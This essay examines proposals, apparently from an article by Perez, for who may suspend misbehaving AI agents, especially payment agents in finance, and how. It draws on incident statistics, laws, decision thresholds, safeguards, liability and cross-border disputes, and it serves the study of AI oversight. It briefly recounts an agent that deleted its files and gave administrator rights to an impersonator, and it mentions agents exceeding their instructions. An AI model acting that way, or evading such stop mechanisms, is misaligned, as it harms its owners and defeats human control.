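Perez divides any power to stop a machine into four dimensions. Technical affordances are the ways of stopping it and any damage the stop may do. Interruption authority covers who may order a stop and who may contest it. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies stopping, and epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts.

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because anyone can see the danger. A chemical plant needs trained people to shut it down in the right sequence. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted a rule, in force since October 2017, that lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. A financial firm could divide the power to suspend an agent in the same way. In the furniture maker's case, the first person to suspect fraud might be a clerk at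 the timber merchant who rings to ask why no money has arrived. The clerk shouldn't be able to suspend the agent, but the call should reach someone who can.

To find out how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Perez classified 1,400 incidents and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows.

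| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or minister | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes harms that were over in a moment, such as a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot, and withdrawing a product afterwards doesn't count as a stop. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many faults that somebody stopped quietly.

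In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to do so or nobody had built the technical means.

| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 236 | 50 |
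| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Agentic systems only, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but agreed on whether anyone could have stopped it in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, agreement on the second question was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez settled the disagreements by fixed rules and personal judgement. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. The no-stop figure still seems fairly reliable, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

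The finding that the missing element was usually authority is weaker. Perez instructed both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that instruction in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is that no one can reliably screen such content could put most of those cases in the other category.

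Perez does not count financial incidents separately. The economic row is the closest match, but it includes people who used AI to commit fraud as well as systems that failed on their own. Of the 30 technical gaps in the agentic row, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The article's main financial example is a hypothetical agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A payments agent probably has more in common with the economic cases than with the robots, because a bank can already refuse its payments, though the bank often has no reason to think it should.

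### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez also read forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law on AI. None settles who may approve a restart.

Most of these laws and measures would do little about a faulty payments agent. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so it can no longer label its output as AI-made. One set of Chinese measures mainly covers illegal content, and the other mainly covers AI that imitates people. One of the Korean acts lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to life or body, so a company's financial loss would not be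 enough.

Vietnam's law is the most promising for finance. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension. Financial firms have 18 months to make their existing systems comply, but the authorities can suspend one sooner if they decide it risks serious harm.

The survey makes finance look less regulated than it is because Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities in which people now use AI. The kill functions in European trading rules and the US market access rule therefore don't appear among the forty, although they bind many trading agents today.

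### Seven candidates for the power

| Who | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds, if it has prepared | The agent's task, instructions and records | Bears losses, but also loses the agent's work | Customers, owners and any supervisor |
| Bank or broker | Seconds | Payments or orders through its own accounts | Depends on who pays for a loss | Contract, complaints and its supervisor |
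| Payment network or exchange | Seconds to minutes | Combined flows, but seldom which agent is behind them | Protects the system, but earns fees from traffic | Published rules and its regulator |
| Model developer | Minutes | Requests to its model, but not the bank's replies | Fears lawsuits and penalties more than a customer's lost business | Mostly terms it wrote itself |
| Financial regulator | Hours or longer | Reports from many firms | Gets more blame for a crash than for a needless pause | Statute, parliament and the courts |
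| Minister | Hours or days | Intelligence and official advice, but little about a firm's positions | Under pressure to be seen to act | Parliament and the courts |
| Court | Days, or hours in an emergency | What the parties put before it | Little stake in the outcome | Public reasons and appeals |

The operator should have the first responsibility for suspending an agent because it alone knows what the agent was meant to do. But people often carry on even when they are able and required to stop. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. A finance director with an unpaid supplier on the phone faces a similar temptation to keep an agent running. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's work should therefore also be able to suspend it, and the bank or broker is best placed to do so.

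Suspension by the developer makes sense when the model is at fault, since the developer may be the only company that can see the same error in requests from hundreds of customers. It is a poor choice for a problem at one customer, unless the developer can suspend only that customer's account.

Regulators can act quickly when the law is clear. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe's regulator on the 12th and the United States on the 13th, before anyone had established the cause. A financial regulator would need equally clear authority and a direct line to the banks and exchanges that would carry out its order. Denton raises the possibility of a new body to hold such powers over payments, but a central bank has the advantage of knowing which payments the economy can't do without.

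Giving ministers the power to suspend an agent makes most sense when the danger extends beyond finance or when only a government has the evidence. That evidence can be hard for anyone else to test. Three days after the order that took Anthropic's models offline, Rozenshtein still found the facts unclear. Courts are usually too slow to make the first decision and are better used to review one made by someone else.

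### How sure to be before suspending

Whoever holds the power can make two mistakes, suspending a sound agent or leaving a harmful one running. Perez wants the law to consider both risks but gives no formula for weighing them. Decision theory has a simple one. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, H the further harm if it keeps running, and C the cost of stopping it wrongly. Leaving it on has an expected cost of p × H, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Suspension is the better choice when

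p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

When the bank's alarm goes off at 9:10, the furniture maker's agent could send another £90,000 to the fraudster if investigating the alarm takes half an hour. Suspending the agent needlessly might cost £1,000 in late fees and a clerk's time. The threshold for suspension is therefore a fraud probability of 1,000 ÷ 91,000, or about 1.1%, so even a faint suspicion is enough to justify it.

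An alarm can justify suspending an agent even if most alarms are false. Suppose the agent goes badly wrong on one day in a thousand, and the alarm goes off on 90% of those days and 1% of normal ones. Only about 8% of alarms would then signal a real fault, but the company should still suspend the agent every time the alarm goes off.

Now suppose forty banks use one company's agent to release wages and supplier payments, and somebody reports that it is misdirecting some of them. Letting the agent run for another hour will cost £20 million if the report is true, while stopping it for that hour will cost £80 million in missed wages and failed deals if the report is false. The threshold for stopping the agent therefore rises to an 80% probability that the report is true.

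Even that figure overstates the case for stopping the agent, because the formula leaves out the cost of stopping a harmful one. The wages would be late whether or not the agent was faulty. If the interruption costs C in both cases, suspension is worthwhile only when p × H is greater than C, and with these numbers it never is. The banks would do better to hold only payments to accounts whose details changed that week, which might prevent £18 million of the harm and cost £2 million in delays. That is worth doing once p passes 2 ÷ 18, or about 11%.

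These calculations all require a rough estimate of p. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a kill switch triggered by preset events works only if people can foresee those events, which they often can't when an agent acts in new situations. A spending cap helps because it limits H even if nobody predicts what will go wrong.

The formula also explains why banks treat agents so differently. Each company weighs only the costs it will bear itself. A bank that must reimburse the £90,000, and expects to spend only £50 on a phone call after a mistaken block, would suspend an agent once the probability of that loss reached about one in 1,800. A bank that has made its customers responsible for their agents bears little of either cost, so it has hardly any reason to monitor them.

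### Checks that can come first, and checks that must wait

When an agent is paying out £3,000 a minute, there is no time to hold a hearing before suspending it. People can settle many of the questions about a suspension in advance, and the rest soon after it happens.

| Safeguard | Before the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Only for a stop that affects many firms | A second person confirms or lifts a stop that one person ordered |
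| Narrow scope | Prepare measures for one payee, one key or one account | Widen or narrow the measure as evidence arrives |
| Time limit | Fix the maximum in the rule or contract | Lift the stop when time runs out, unless someone shows it is still needed |
| Notice | Only if a warning wouldn't help a thief move the money | At once, with reasons |
| Review | Name the reviewer and the deadline | Someone who didn't order the stop hears the operator |
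| Compensation | Agree who pays for a mistake | Pay it |
| Published records | Publish the criteria | Publish what happened once it is safe to do so |
| Restart conditions | Agree the standard tests | Add any that the particular fault calls for |

The first step in every case must be to check that the order is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants the identity check and the means of enforcement to be outside the agent.

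The companies that would have to cooperate to stop an agent also need a binding plan. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, antivirus firms and the companies that run internet addresses worked together voluntarily to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez recalled that nobody could force the others to do anything because they would have quit. Perez proposes a plan, agreed before an agent goes into use, that obliges each company to do its part in stopping the agent. The EU's AI Act already requires some suppliers to sign agreements on technical access, but those agreements concern compliance with the act.

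Perez would let a public agency give emergency orders to model hosts, computing companies and operators of the gateways that connect agents to their tools. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting and who certifies them. Affected parties would get prompt review. Perez doesn't specify how long an order should last. US environmental law, one of the article's models, allows emergency orders of up to sixty days, which would be far too long for an agent that pays wages. A few hours would be more reasonable for one company's payments agent, with each renewal requiring better evidence than the last.

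Existing rules provide only patchy review of suspensions and similar orders. Under PSD2, a bank must lift a block once the reason for it ends, but has no deadline for finding out whether it has ended. The GENIUS Act requires that orders to freeze stablecoins be open to review but leaves the procedure to other laws. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let only the company that receives an order contest it. Lawfare reported that Legion LegalTech, a startup, had to sue the US government to contest the June order to Anthropic.

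Review can also fail after the challenger wins, because the authority can replace the blocked order with a similar one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the measure because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this wasn't contempt. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An authority forced to lift a suspension of every agent built on one model could respond in much the same way, so the law should let the reviewer reject a repeat order that rests on no new evidence.

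The grounding of the 737 MAX is a better example of how to end a suspension. US regulators let the plane fly again in November 2020, after twenty months, once they had specified a software change and other corrections that each aircraft needed first. They had set no return date in advance. An agent could likewise return to work once its operator had corrected the fault and someone else had tested the correction. If the suspension also has a time limit, the limit may run out before the repair is done. The authority should then have to show that the danger remains to keep the agent suspended, perhaps while allowing it to make small payments to known suppliers.

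Two of Perez's other reforms would make all of these decisions easier. The first is to delay the irreversible step, for example by holding a transfer before it settles, which reduces H and gives a second person time to review it. Delaying every transfer would end instant payments, so this reform suits large sums and unfamiliar accounts. The second is to require banks to maintain a minimum service, such as authorising payments, without AI, which reduces C. A bank that can still pay wages by another route can justify suspending an agent on much weaker evidence.

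### Paying for a wrong stop, or a late one

An operator that waits too long to suspend an agent will find it hard to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. On that view, a director who deploys an agent without a way to revoke its authority has failed to take an available precaution. Courts have not yet settled how far this responsibility extends. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, will test what safeguards a developer owes the public.

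Blycha and colleagues also discuss strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, even if no one proves carelessness. This would give operators a strong reason to suspend early. They warn that operators could hardly manage or insure the risk without better records of who authorised what, so the rule might put firms off using agents at all.

If a bank owed full compensation for every wrongful suspension, it would hesitate to stop an agent quickly, but if it owed nothing, it would block agents too freely. One compromise is to excuse a suspension that was reasonable given what the bank knew at the time, but make the bank pay if it keeps the block in place after the reason for it has gone. The bank's liability would then depend mainly on its later review, when it has more time to decide. The contract could also set a daily sum in advance, which is simpler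 than proving the customer's actual loss, such as the cost of a late delivery.

Public authorities are harder to sue. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is generally exempt from damages unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. A business that lost money because of a mistaken order from such a body would need a compensation scheme in the law that grants the power to suspend agents.

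The rules should also protect the person who suspends an agent. Perez borrows the phrase "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. If the accounts clerk is held personally responsible for every missed payment and false alarm, the clerk will wait for the director instead of suspending the agent.

Suspending an agent does not necessarily release its owner from the deals it makes. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes actual authority, which the owner has given, from ostensible authority, which others reasonably believe the agent has. Revocation ends actual authority, but ostensible authority can last until the other side hears about the revocation. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he still had to pay a trader who had dealt with the agent before and did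 not know of the change.

An AI system is not a legal person, so courts would apply these rules by analogy. If they did, and the furniture maker revoked its agent's authority at 9:15, an order for oak the agent placed at 9:16 could still bind the company if the merchant had dealt with the agent for months and had received no notice. A block by the bank would do even less, because it stops the payment but leaves the agent's authority to order in place. The company would still owe for the oak and would be late in paying.

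Blycha and colleagues suggest setting the rules for revocation in contracts. A supplier would agree to check the agent's authority before each deal, and a revocation would count as notice once it appeared in a shared record. The contract would also settle who bears any loss between the revocation and its recording. Because a contract can't bind people who haven't signed it, they think legislation would be needed to cover them. Where ending the agent's authority altogether would do too much damage, the contract could narrow it instead, for example to orders below £500.

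### When one country orders a stop and another objects

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a solvent Dutch lender with a Russian parent. In April 2022, after the United States imposed sanctions on it, Microsoft cut off its email and Amazon gave notice that it planned to withdraw its cloud services, according to Global Trade Review's *Solvent but bankrupt*. On 22 April a Dutch court placed the bank under the control of bankruptcy trustees. Losing its technology was only one cause of the bankruptcy. The sanctions had also paralysed its payment systems, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*.

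The trustees then went to court because they could not open the bank's mailboxes. The judge ordered Microsoft's Irish company to give them access and not to destroy the data, with a penalty of €10 million a day up to €100 million. According to the insolvency-law site bobwessels.nl, the judge did not find it plausible that giving the trustees access would break American or European sanctions. Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank’s bankruptcy case* reports that the court criticised Microsoft for considering only its own interests.

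The suppliers had reason to be cautious, because a company that serves a sanctioned customer risks heavy penalties, while the harm from cutting off too much falls on the customer and its depositors. A model developer that received an unclear order about a bank's agent would face the same choice and probably cut off the whole account. The Dutch judgment helped the trustees get access to the records, but it came too late to keep the bank open.

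Courts also disagree about how far their orders reach. Perez contrasts Canada's Supreme Court, which upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, with the EU's Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. If a US authority ordered a developer to stop serving a German bank's agent and a German court ordered it to continue, the developer would have to break one of the orders. In practice, the agent would usually stop, because any one of the companies it depends on can halt it.

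European governments have worried that a foreign government could cut off their software services since reports in 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after US sanctions. Lawfare notes that Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. In November 2025 the German software company SAP signed an agreement to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud if a foreign government tried to cut them off, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). A bank would have to negotiate its own protection. It could ask for a copy of its agent's records on machines in its own country and for time to move pending payments elsewhere.

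Governments could also agree in advance to respect one another's decisions. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a US agency that would review the security of advanced models, with statutory emergency powers, safeguards against industry capture, and a path to mutual recognition among allies. If British and American authorities accepted each other's tests, a bank in London could restart its agent without waiting for two approvals. Mutual recognition would not have saved Amsterdam Trade Bank, because the sanctions targeted the bank, not a fault in its software.
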